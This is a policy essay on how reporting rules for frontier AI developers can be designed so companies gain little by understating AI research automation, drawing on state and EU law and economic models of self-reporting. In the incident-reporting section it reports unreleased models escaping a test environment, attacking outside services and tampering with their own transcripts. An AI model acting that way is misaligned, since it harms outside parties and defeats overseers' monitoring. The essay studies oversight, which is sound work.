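# How to design reporting rules that weaken the incentive to under-report AI capability gains

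## What AI developers must report today, and why they might understate it

Reporting rules for artificial intelligence (AI) legally require the companies that build AI models to tell a government or the public what those models can do and what dangers they pose. Governments rely on these rules because they have few other ways to find out. A handful of companies train the most capable models, test them first, and often use them internally before outsiders see them. California has had a reporting rule since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules under its AI Act.

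All these rules depend on honest reporting by companies that have a stake in what they report. If truthfully reporting a large advance brings new duties, a delayed release or hostile attention from politicians, a company has a reason to report a smaller one. Tax offices and pollution inspectors face the same problem. In AI, the problem is most serious for reports on AI's growing role in building AI, because outsiders can see so little of it.

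### AI that does AI research

AI research and development (R&D) is all the work that goes into building a better model, from devising experiments to writing and fixing the code that runs them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, splits this work roughly between engineers, who write and fix code and gather data, and scientists, who form hypotheses and decide which experiments deserve computing power. AI research automation is the share of this work that AI systems do, and research acceleration is how much faster AI progresses as a result.

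A high share of work done by AI does not guarantee a large acceleration. If AI does 80% of the work on a project instantly and people take as long as before on the remaining 20%, the project runs five times as fast, and improving the automated part further cannot speed it up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues base one of their scenarios on it, in which AI takes over coding and experiments but people still have to come up with the research programmes, so progress stays at a manageable pace. In a rival scenario, AI takes over the remaining tasks too. It makes research perhaps 20% more productive at first, but research later runs at ten times the human-only rate, then a hundred times, then a thousand.

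*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind the faster scenario, in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort (*r*), which compares the growth in research labour from each round of progress with the growing difficulty of the next round. Once AI does all of the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds its pace if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. The paper cites historical estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held back progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Shortages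 of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that last for months could all prevent this.

Nobody outside the companies can settle which scenario is under way. Estimating *r* properly requires knowing how a company divides its R&D spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running the AI that does the research, and only the company has those figures. Public benchmarks help with less advanced research tasks, such as coding, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for proposing research ideas or setting a team's direction. Realistic tests of those abilities would need the private codebases and experiment records of a working laboratory. They thought a very large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

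Outsiders have to rely on whatever the companies choose to publish. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published two of the most specific figures. According to Chan and colleagues, it reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reported that the share of R&D work AI completed on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% to 26% in the roughly six months to August 2026. The statements that Chan and colleagues quote from OpenAI and Google contain no percentages, only descriptions of AI at work in "practically all parts of the company" or in almost all coding and technical design. Nobody can use this material to rank the three companies or tell whether one has pulled ahead.

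### Three ways to report too little

Under-reporting means reporting less than the developer's own evidence supports. The crudest form is a false statement, such as a filing that gives 20% when the company's records show 40%.

A developer can also tell the truth with a flattering measure, and Anthropic's two figures show how much room there is. Both describe the same company in the same year, and one is three times the other, because writing code is only a part of research and the part that AI took over first. A company that wished to look unremarkable could report the 26% and leave out the 80%. Every word of the filing would be accurate. (Anthropic published both, which is to its credit.)

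The last form of under-reporting is a decision not to measure. A company that never works out how much of its research AI does has no figure to hide and no document for an investigator to find. The gap may not be deliberate, as Toner and colleagues observe that companies often lack any incentive to spend much on collecting such information. Either way, the government doesn't get the figure, and a rule that punishes only lies makes not knowing the safest course for the company.

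### What the law asks for now

In the United States, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose alarming new capabilities or dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September). Bills are before Congress, but no federal statute fills this gap, and the duties that exist come from the states.

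California's is the oldest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he had vetoed a stricter bill, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, which readers can find in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The few companies over both lines are the frontier developers whose reports matter most, and they owe four things:

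- **A published framework.** The developer describes how it sets and tests the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of internal use. It must then comply with what it has written.
- **A transparency report for each new model.** This contains summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It falls due when the developer deploys the model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party.
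- **A confidential summary of internal risk.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer itself specifies, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of how its own in-house use of these models could lead to a catastrophe.
- **Incident reports.** The developer has 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

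For AI research automation, the confidential summary matters most, because a model used only inside the company never triggers a transparency report. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments, lawmakers replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries, which the statute exempts from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but it has no similar duty to publish what it learns about internal use.

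New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but is now close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewritten text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and requires the same framework, transparency reports and quarterly summaries. Where the two laws differ, New York's is usually stricter. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and get the agreement of a new office inside the Department of Financial Services if they want to submit summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. That office has opened its register of large developers,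 and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing its law.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission explains that the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, identifying and analysing what the Act calls systemic risks, before they place a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The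 EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, by demanding information or access to a model or by ordering a recall, began a year later, on the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models used only inside a company are again the weak point, because the report is tied to a market launch, and Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not cover internal use at all if it takes place outside the EU.

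### What these duties leave out

None of this obliges a developer to state how much of its research AI now does. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, went through the rules in August 2026 and found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. It listed five kinds of information that governments would want:

1. general measures of AI capability;
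2. measures of skill at AI research in particular;
3. figures on each company's own automation, such as how often people review the work that AI does;
4. the company's risk management and its incidents;
5. the documents that set out how its models should behave.

The state laws touch only risk management and incidents. The rest reaches the public voluntarily and in part, or not at all.

This is because both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. The list does not include research acceleration, so a developer could double the speed of its research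 in a quarter without having to report it to the state, unless its own assessment connected the change to one of the listed dangers.

Toner and colleagues point out that several companies already name automated AI research in their safety frameworks as a trigger for stronger precautions. California and New York both require a developer to comply with its own framework, so a company can be indirectly required to assess its own automation of AI research. But the company wrote the trigger and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

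Incident reporting has a similar gap. In July 2026 a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. In IFP's reading, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident (New York's was not yet in force). Most of the statutory definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. A lawyer might argue that it applies here, since Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But the clause applies only if the incident demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

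The state laws directly address only one of the three forms of under-reporting. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and punish violations with a fine, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. They do little to prevent a developer from choosing a flattering measure, because those that cover internal research do not specify which indicators a company must report, a complaint Chan and colleagues make about current reporting frameworks generally. They do even less to prevent a developer from deciding not to measure. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of internal risk, but one whose framework calls for few assessments will have few to summarise. California's reporting portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts incident reports and these summaries under the Act, but has no form for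 a capability level or a rate of progress.

Whether the law should require such figures is disputed. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want policymakers to consider standardised, compulsory reporting of the key indicators to governments and auditors. IFP wants the same information made public, but would leave most of it to voluntary disclosure and keep legal mandates for risk management. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government praised how freely companies share information in private, and Toner and colleagues caution that a strict duty to report could let company lawyers decide what to share and make everyone more guarded. That worry is fair, but informal candour is harder when the stakes are high, which is when a government will most want these figures.

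### Which way will the numbers lean?

Developers have several reasons to understate their capability gains. A high figure can bring new duties, and under some companies' own frameworks it already does. It could also lead to delay. IFP proposes that the government work out thresholds for automated research now and, if a company crosses one, encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or applications. IFP does not think today's evidence justifies such a step, but a developer that expects one has a reason to report figures below the threshold. Companies also have a political reason to understate. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, and a ban on AI data centres has already been proposed. No company would want its own quarterly filing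 used to argue for such measures.

The details of how a company uses AI in its research are valuable to its rivals. A company may withhold them for that reason alone, and outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting trade secrets or hiding capability gains.

Developers have equally real incentives to play up their capability gains. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. OpenAI has publicly set itself the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which gives it a reason to show that it is on schedule. For a developer that sells coding tools, reporting that the tools write most of its own code is a strong advertisement to customers. The same report can help it recruit talented researchers who want to do the most exciting work.

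There is little evidence on whether the incentive to overstate or the incentive to understate is stronger. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its recent Mythos models on a new and steeper trend of capability growth, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the gap reflects bias, the bias is toward overstatement, but it may only reflect a different choice of tests. Toner and colleagues, however, concluded from private conversations that heavy use of AI inside the companies is real and "not merely marketing hype". Honest mistakes also contribute, since researchers can misjudge how much AI helps them, and at least one well-known study found that AI tools slowed some programmers down.

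It is unclear whether companies overstate or understate their capability gains, and the answer probably depends on who will read the report. A company has reason to give investors and customers a high number and to give a low one to a regulator who can impose duties on it, and it may do both in the same month. The figures that companies volunteered in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how candid they would be under a rule with consequences, because those figures had almost no legal consequences when they were published. A rule that guards only against low reports would also miss part of the problem. Inflated figures can push a legislature into restrictions that the facts do not support, and a government that has discounted several of them may discount the accurate one that follows. Drafters can at least set the two incentives against each other by requiring companies to use the same measures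 in regulatory filings as they use in public and to explain any difference.

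## Calculate what a developer gains by under-reporting

A developer's incentive to under-report depends on three quantities that the drafter of a reporting rule can estimate before it takes effect. The saving, *b*, is the cost of the duties, delays and restrictions that a truthful report would bring. The chance of detection, *q*, is the probability that the regulator discovers the understatement and can prove it. The penalty, *F*, is the developer's total cost if detected, including the fine, lost contracts and any duties it has to take on late.

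A developer that under-reports saves *b* for certain and pays *F* with probability *q*, so lying costs it *qF* on average. Honesty pays when

*qF* ≥ *b*

To satisfy the truth-telling condition, the expected penalty for under-reporting must be at least as large as the gain. If under-reporting saves a developer $100 million and the regulator has a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty must be at least $1 billion. If the chance falls to 5%, the minimum penalty doubles to $2 billion.

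The condition assumes a company that cares only about average costs. A company whose directors fear a scandal, or whose staff refuse to sign a false filing, will stay honest at a lower penalty. A company that believes a six-month delay would let its rivals overtake it will put *b* far higher than its accountants would. The saving is also net of any benefit from reporting a high number. Such a number may impress investors, but only if they see it, so a confidential filing, such as California's quarterly summary, removes that benefit.

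If a law punishes only false statements, *F* is zero for a developer that picks a flattering measure or never measures, and raising the maximum fine tenfold would not change that.

Most designs open to a drafter change one of the terms:

- **The saving.** Graduated obligations, which grow in small steps as the reported level rises, reduce *b*, because shaving a few points off the figure then avoids only a few points' worth of duties. Information-only reporting, under which a truthful report cannot by itself bring a penalty or restriction, reduces it nearly to nothing.
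- **The chance of detection.** Auditable figures, which an outsider can check against compute logs, invoices or payroll, raise *q*. So do outside measurement and protection for employees who speak up.
- **The penalty.** Fines raise *F*, and a law that also punishes failure to measure extends *F* to developers who would otherwise escape it. A safe harbour, which reduces penalties for those who disclose under stated conditions, lowers *F* for a developer that wants to correct an earlier false report.

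*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes reports on the models that companies use in-house, concedes that outsiders may find such reports hard to verify but holds that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead". It points out that reports leave a written record, which helps regulators if a developer's safety claims later prove incomplete or misleading. Such a record raises both *q* and *F*, and it may be enough to deter under-reporting where a report leads at worst to further questions, but this is much less likely where the report triggers obligations that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

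### A worked example with a cliff edge

Every figure in this example is invented. A rule requires developers to report an automation index, which runs from 0 (people do all of a developer's AI research) to 100 (AI does all of it). Below 50, a developer has no further duties. At 50, a cliff-edge threshold, duties costing $400 million begin all at once. The regulator's chance of detecting an understatement is one percentage point for each index point understated, because larger understatements contradict more of the evidence.

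If a developer above the line decides to lie, it will report 49, because a lower figure would raise its risk of detection without saving it any more money. The lie saves $400 million whatever the true index is, so the smallest penalty that deters it is $400 million divided by the chance of detection.

| True index | Understatement if it reports 49 | Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
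|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 point | 1% | $40 billion |
| 52 | 3 points | 3% | about $13.3 billion |
| 55 | 6 points | 6% | about $6.7 billion |
| 60 | 11 points | 11% | about $3.6 billion |
| 70 | 21 points | 21% | about $1.9 billion |
| 90 | 41 points | 41% | about $980 million |

The incentive to under-report is strongest for developers just above the threshold. A developer at 52 needs to understate its capabilities only slightly, which is hard to detect and easy to defend as a matter of judgement, and it saves as much as a developer at 90 would by under-reporting. A drafter who thinks mainly about the most advanced company will set the penalty too low to deter one that has just crossed the threshold. The penalties needed to deter developers near the threshold are also far above the maximum fines in California's and New York's laws.

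Suppose the regulator could credibly threaten a $4 billion penalty. Developers at 59 and above would tell the truth, and those from 50 to 58 would report 49. A report of 49 could then mean anything from 49 to 58, so the regulator could not tell which developers were between 50 and 58, the range it set the threshold to monitor. A tax office with millions of returns could spot bunching, an unusual cluster of reported values just below a threshold, but a handful of frontier developers would file too few reports to form a cluster.

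Large penalties also fall on honest mistakes. A developer whose true index is 52 may measure carefully and still get 49. If the regulator cannot tell an error from a lie, a $13.3 billion penalty costs this developer $400 million on average, as much as the duties themselves. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects it. But a developer that lies can also claim good faith, and the claim is most believable when the understatement is small.

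Better detection would deter under-reporting more effectively here than a bigger fine. If audits gave the regulator a 20% chance of catching any understatement, however slight, a $2 billion penalty would deter both a developer at 50 and one at 55. That penalty is still enormous, but it is a twentieth of what would be needed to deter the developer at 50 without better detection.

### Set the price of honesty below the price of silence

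A drafter who cannot raise the penalty for under-reporting can reduce what a developer loses by reporting honestly. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out this principle for people who report their own harmful acts, as companies do under environmental and safety rules. For example, a factory that spills waste might have a 10% chance of being caught and face a $100 million fine if caught, which makes its expected penalty $10 million. If the regulator offers a guaranteed penalty of $9.9 million to any factory that reports its own spill, reporting is cheaper than staying silent. A spill still costs the factory almost $10 million, so it has nearly as much reason as before to prevent one.

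Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect companies that report themselves, and those companies bear less risk because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. But the offer works only if the regulator keeps looking for unreported spills. If it stops, the expected penalty for not reporting falls, and a company no longer saves money by reporting and paying $9.9 million.

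The same reasoning shows how much a truthful report can cost a developer before under-reporting becomes cheaper. With a penalty of $1 billion in the running example, reporting 49 costs a developer an average of $30 million if its true result is 52, and $210 million if it is 70. The developer at 52 will report truthfully if the duties that follow cost slightly less than $30 million, but not if they cost $400 million.

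The analogy with a spill is imperfect because a capability gain is not an offence. The state wants to prevent spills, so Kaplow and Shavell have a reason to keep what a violator pays for reporting close to the expected penalty. A regulator that mainly wants to know about capability gains can impose duties that cost the developer far less than that, or no duties at all. But the duties may themselves make the public safer, and cheaper duties may be weaker. A drafter must therefore decide whether $400 million of precautions that developers evade are worth more than $30 million of precautions that they accept. Near the threshold, I expect the smaller package to be worth more, because the regulator also gets the information.

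### When it pays not to know

A developer can avoid choosing between honesty and lying by never measuring its capability gains. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this for companies that sell possibly dangerous products. Each company starts out not knowing how much harm its product does and can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because a silent company may never have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests must publish whatever it finds. This makes testing less valuable to companies, so fewer of them test.

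Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have but gives them less reason to gather more. Polinsky and Shavell warn that, in the extreme case, a duty to disclose could defeat its own purpose by leaving companies with little to disclose.

The running example shows how the problem interacts with fines. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its index is 45 or 55, and that the duties apply only to a developer that knows it has reached 50. Staying ignorant costs nothing. If it measures and the answer is 55, its cheapest course depends on the penalty for lying:

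- With a $1 billion penalty it will report 49, at an average cost of $60 million. Since there is only an even chance of finding 55, measuring costs it $30 million in expectation.
- With a $7 billion penalty it will tell the truth and pay $400 million. Measuring now costs it $200 million in expectation.

The fine that deters false reporting also makes it almost seven times as expensive for a developer to know its capability gains. Raising penalties for false reports without addressing measurement may therefore reduce both false reports and the number of figures reported, because developers have more reason not to measure.

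Companies have their own reasons to measure. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information keeps some value for the company even under mandatory disclosure. To divide its budget between researchers and computing power, an AI developer needs some idea of how much work its models do, but a manager's rough, unwritten estimate is enough for that.

The direct remedy is to require measurement. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate what companies learn, mandatory disclosure would have no such drawback. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every test that matters. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A prescribed test of AI research automation would have similar gaps, and they would open faster because the work changes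 from month to month.

A drafter can also treat a developer that has not measured as if it were above the line. In the example, failing to measure would then cost $400 million, against an expected $200 million for measuring and reporting truthfully. The case for this presumption rests on what developers know before they measure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that mandatory disclosure by sellers is socially desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that the best outcome depends on buyer and seller being equally informed at the start, and that owners often know more about their assets even before they investigate. AI developers surely do, because their engineers can tell whether they still write their own code long before anyone compiles an index. The developers that suspect a high figure therefore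 have the most reason to avoid producing one, and a regulator can reasonably take a missing measurement as a sign that the number is high.

### When today's report sets tomorrow's duties

The calculation has treated each report as a single event, but developers file every quarter or year, and governments revise their rules based on what they learn. Economists first studied the resulting problem, called the ratchet effect, in planned economies. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) described the near-universal practice of basing future targets partly on current performance. A factory manager who beats this year's target earns a reward now but faces a harder target next year, which is a reason to hold back.

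In the running example, suppose that a truthful report of 52 also leads the legislature to add $100 million of duties in each of the next three years. Ignoring interest, the saving from a lie rises from $400 million to $700 million, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from $13.3 billion to about $23.3 billion. Even if the developer sees only an even chance of the extra duties, they add $150 million to its expected saving.

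The problem is worse when the government can't commit to how it will treat developers later. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner and a firm over two periods. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, and the planner sets new terms after seeing the first period's output. A highly productive firm earns more in the second period if the planner still thinks it may be unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less in the first. To get such a firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer more generous first-period terms than it would if the two never dealt with each other again. For AI reporting, this suggests keeping the burdens of honest reporting especially low in a rule's early years, when developers are still finding out what the government does with their figures.

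Evidence on the strength of the ratchet effect is mixed. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment on employment, but labour market competition nearly eliminated them. That remedy is hard to apply to AI developers, because letting them choose a more lenient regulator would defeat the purpose of regulation. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised managers' targets after a good year. Managers who had done well nevertheless saw their next targets as easier, and the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. This pattern was more pronounced where long-term commitments were more credible.

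AI regulation lacks credible long-term commitments. New York rewrote its RAISE Act before the original took effect, and developers cannot assume that today's thresholds will survive the next election. A statute can reduce this uncertainty by stating how duties will respond to reported capability levels over several years, and by barring the regulator from tightening a company's terms because of that company's own report. A later legislature could repeal either provision, so they will reduce the ratchet effect but not remove it.

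An early lie also creates problems for the developer later, which weakens the incentive to under-report. If a developer at 52 reports 49 and reaches 60 a year later, an honest second report shows a jump of 11 points when the true rise was 8. The developer must either explain the jump or keep lying, and reporting 49 again would understate the true figure by 11 points. Regular reporting therefore makes an early lie harder to sustain, provided that someone compares each filing with the previous ones.

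### Make developers bet on their claims

The truth-telling condition takes the chance of detection as given. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines what a regulator can enforce when its only evidence is a sample of a model's behaviour, so that a non-compliant model may pass by luck. In the paper's scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps what the provider may earn, based on how the model performs on the sample. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider cannot, on average, recover its fee, while every compliant provider can find a profitable licence.

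Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing services must also count as failing. A rule that demands more than 65% accuracy for each of two groups of users doesn't meet this condition. Suppose one model scores 90% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another model does the reverse. Both models fail, but a provider that picks between them by coin toss scores 70% for each group and passes without improving either model.

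Rules that set a threshold for an average avoid this problem. Checklists usually don't, because a provider that fails any item fails the whole, and the combined set of failures is rarely convex. The regulator can fix this by failing the mixtures as well, but it would then reject some providers that meet the requirement. This favors a single averaged index rather than a list of separate triggers, although an average can hide a very high level of automation in one part of the work.

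The proof rests on assumptions that fit capability reports poorly. Providers must be rational and act on expected profit. One provider's outcome also must not depend on what the others do, but frontier developers are racing each other, so the value of avoiding a delay depends on whether rivals are delayed too. Finally, the regulator must be able to sample the service that the provider sells, but a developer that wants to look less capable can submit a weaker model for testing and keep a stronger one for its own researchers.

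Singh and colleagues treat rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable because regulators cannot observe those properties. AI research automation is internal to a company, and testing through a public interface will not show how a developer divides its research between people and machines. The evidence is in the developer's payroll, compute logs and code records, and a regulator can raise *q* only if the law gives it a way to check the reported figure against them.

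## Choose figures that are hard to shade

The choice of figure largely determines how likely under-reporting is to be detected. Auditable figures rest on records that an outsider can check, while self-estimated figures rest on the developer's own judgement or model. The best records are those that a company already keeps for another reason and would find difficult to falsify. For example, payroll records have to match what employees receive and what the tax office expects, and a cloud supplier keeps its own copy of each invoice. An engineer's opinion that AI has made her twice as productive can't be checked against any outside record of this kind.

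Many figures combine records with later judgements. A compute log is a record, but someone at the company decides which jobs count as research. Drafters should therefore ask how much of each figure depends on such judgements.

### Measures of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects, and grades each for feasibility and commercial sensitivity. The table covers eight of them. The sensitivity grades are the paper's, and the second column lists the records an auditor would most naturally request.

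| Measure | Record that could confirm it | How it can mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution across research, internal use and customers | Job logs, cloud invoices, electricity bills | Companies sort jobs differently, and customer demand also moves the split | High |
| Capital share (compute as a percentage of R&D spending) | Ledgers, tax filings | Rises with a larger training run or dearer chips | Moderate |
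| Researcher headcount by team | Payroll | Moves with funding and strategy as well as automation | Moderate to high |
| AI permission lists | Access settings, approval logs | Practice may differ from the written rule | Moderate to high |
| Researchers' time by activity | Time-tracking software | Misses thinking done away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Raw responses | Answers are subjective | Low |
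| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Sign-off forms, AI-written memos | Staff may play down AI's part | High |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Monitoring logs | Misses whatever the monitors miss | Moderate to high |

Staff surveys are the easiest of these to publish but among the hardest to check. Records of compute distribution are excellent but highly sensitive, so voluntary disclosure will tend to produce the weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals are suitable for publication, but a regulator needs each company's own figure because a total doesn't reveal one developer's understatement.

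In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a usable compute log, which would record details of each job such as the user, the type of chip, the hours, the model and whether the output feeds into training. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, separate research that improves capabilities from everything else, and estimate how much compute stood idle. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, customers 19% and idle chips 7%. An auditor can compare the total with invoices and electricity use, then inspect a random sample of jobs to check how the company classified them. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method would be unreliable under strong pressure to cheat, but they think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

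Capital share is simpler to calculate but harder to interpret. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers and other costs, which gives a capital share of 75%. An extra training run costing $2 billion raises it to 80%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. If compute prices halve instead, the share falls to 60%. A company can also lower the share through accounting, because the annual cost of its chips halves if it writes them off over six years instead of three. A rule can fix the write-off period and require developers to report the compute distribution alongside the capital share, so that a regulator can see whether training or the daily use of AI agents caused a rise.

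Headcount is easy to confirm, but it may rise, not fall, as AI improves. People become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company may keep hiring researchers until AI can do the last task that needs them. A permission list states which actions AI systems may take, such as starting a training run or changing production code, and what human approval each requires. It can be checked against the company's software settings, which show whether an agent can start a run alone, and against approval logs, which show whether a manager took ten minutes over each decision or approved fifty in that time.

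Counts of AI misbehaviour need the most careful definition. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its live monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or some 20,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. A company could truthfully report any of these numbers, and the smallest depends largely on how many reviewers it employs. A company that monitors more will also find more misbehaviour, so a filing should state what share of agent activity the monitors covered. Otherwise, the rule will reward companies for monitoring less.

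Surveys are weak evidence even when everyone answers honestly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. In an earlier METR trial (Becker et al., 2025), experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at estimating their own speed.

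### Models used inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* offers a disclosure table for models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as research, evaluation or generating training data. The version below shortens the table's examples and adds records that could confirm them.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Record that could confirm it |
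|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal inference that runs on these models | Saved test runs, job logs |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Agent transcripts, code-review history |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring in place; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | System settings, test reports |
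| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how often the company reviews its practices | Access lists, dated policies |

The usage figures would help a regulator most. Transcripts show when a person last intervened, and code systems usually record who approved a change and when. The capability scores are easier to shade, because developers fill in the table with results on a few public benchmarks "you consider especially relevant" to automating AI research. A developer that wanted to look ordinary could choose tests on which its model did badly. The rule should name the tests, although a named test stops being informative once the best models score too high on it. The paper notes that the two tests it suggests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be nearing that point. It suggests new scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

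Pretraining loss is an alternative that does not depend on a set of tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's loss trend in November 2026 and proposed common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An auditor with access to the saved model could recalculate the loss on a fixed text. But pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could make a large capability gain there without changing its reported loss.

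### What banks did when their own estimates set their costs

Banking offers the best evidence of how firms estimate their own figures when honest estimates cost them money. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, its shareholders' money, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. Capital costs more than borrowed money. Under the Basel II rules, which reached German banks in 2007, a bank with an approved model could use its own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default, and a lower estimate meant it needed less capital.

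*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) studied the change using German loan records. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the regulator's standard formula. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. Loans made under the models required less capital than loans under the formula, but defaulted more often.

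The financial crisis fell in this period, and even a model built in good faith might have failed to predict it. The interest rates are harder to explain that way. Banks charged higher rates on the loans made under their models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier and that the risk estimates they used to set prices differed from the ones they reported.

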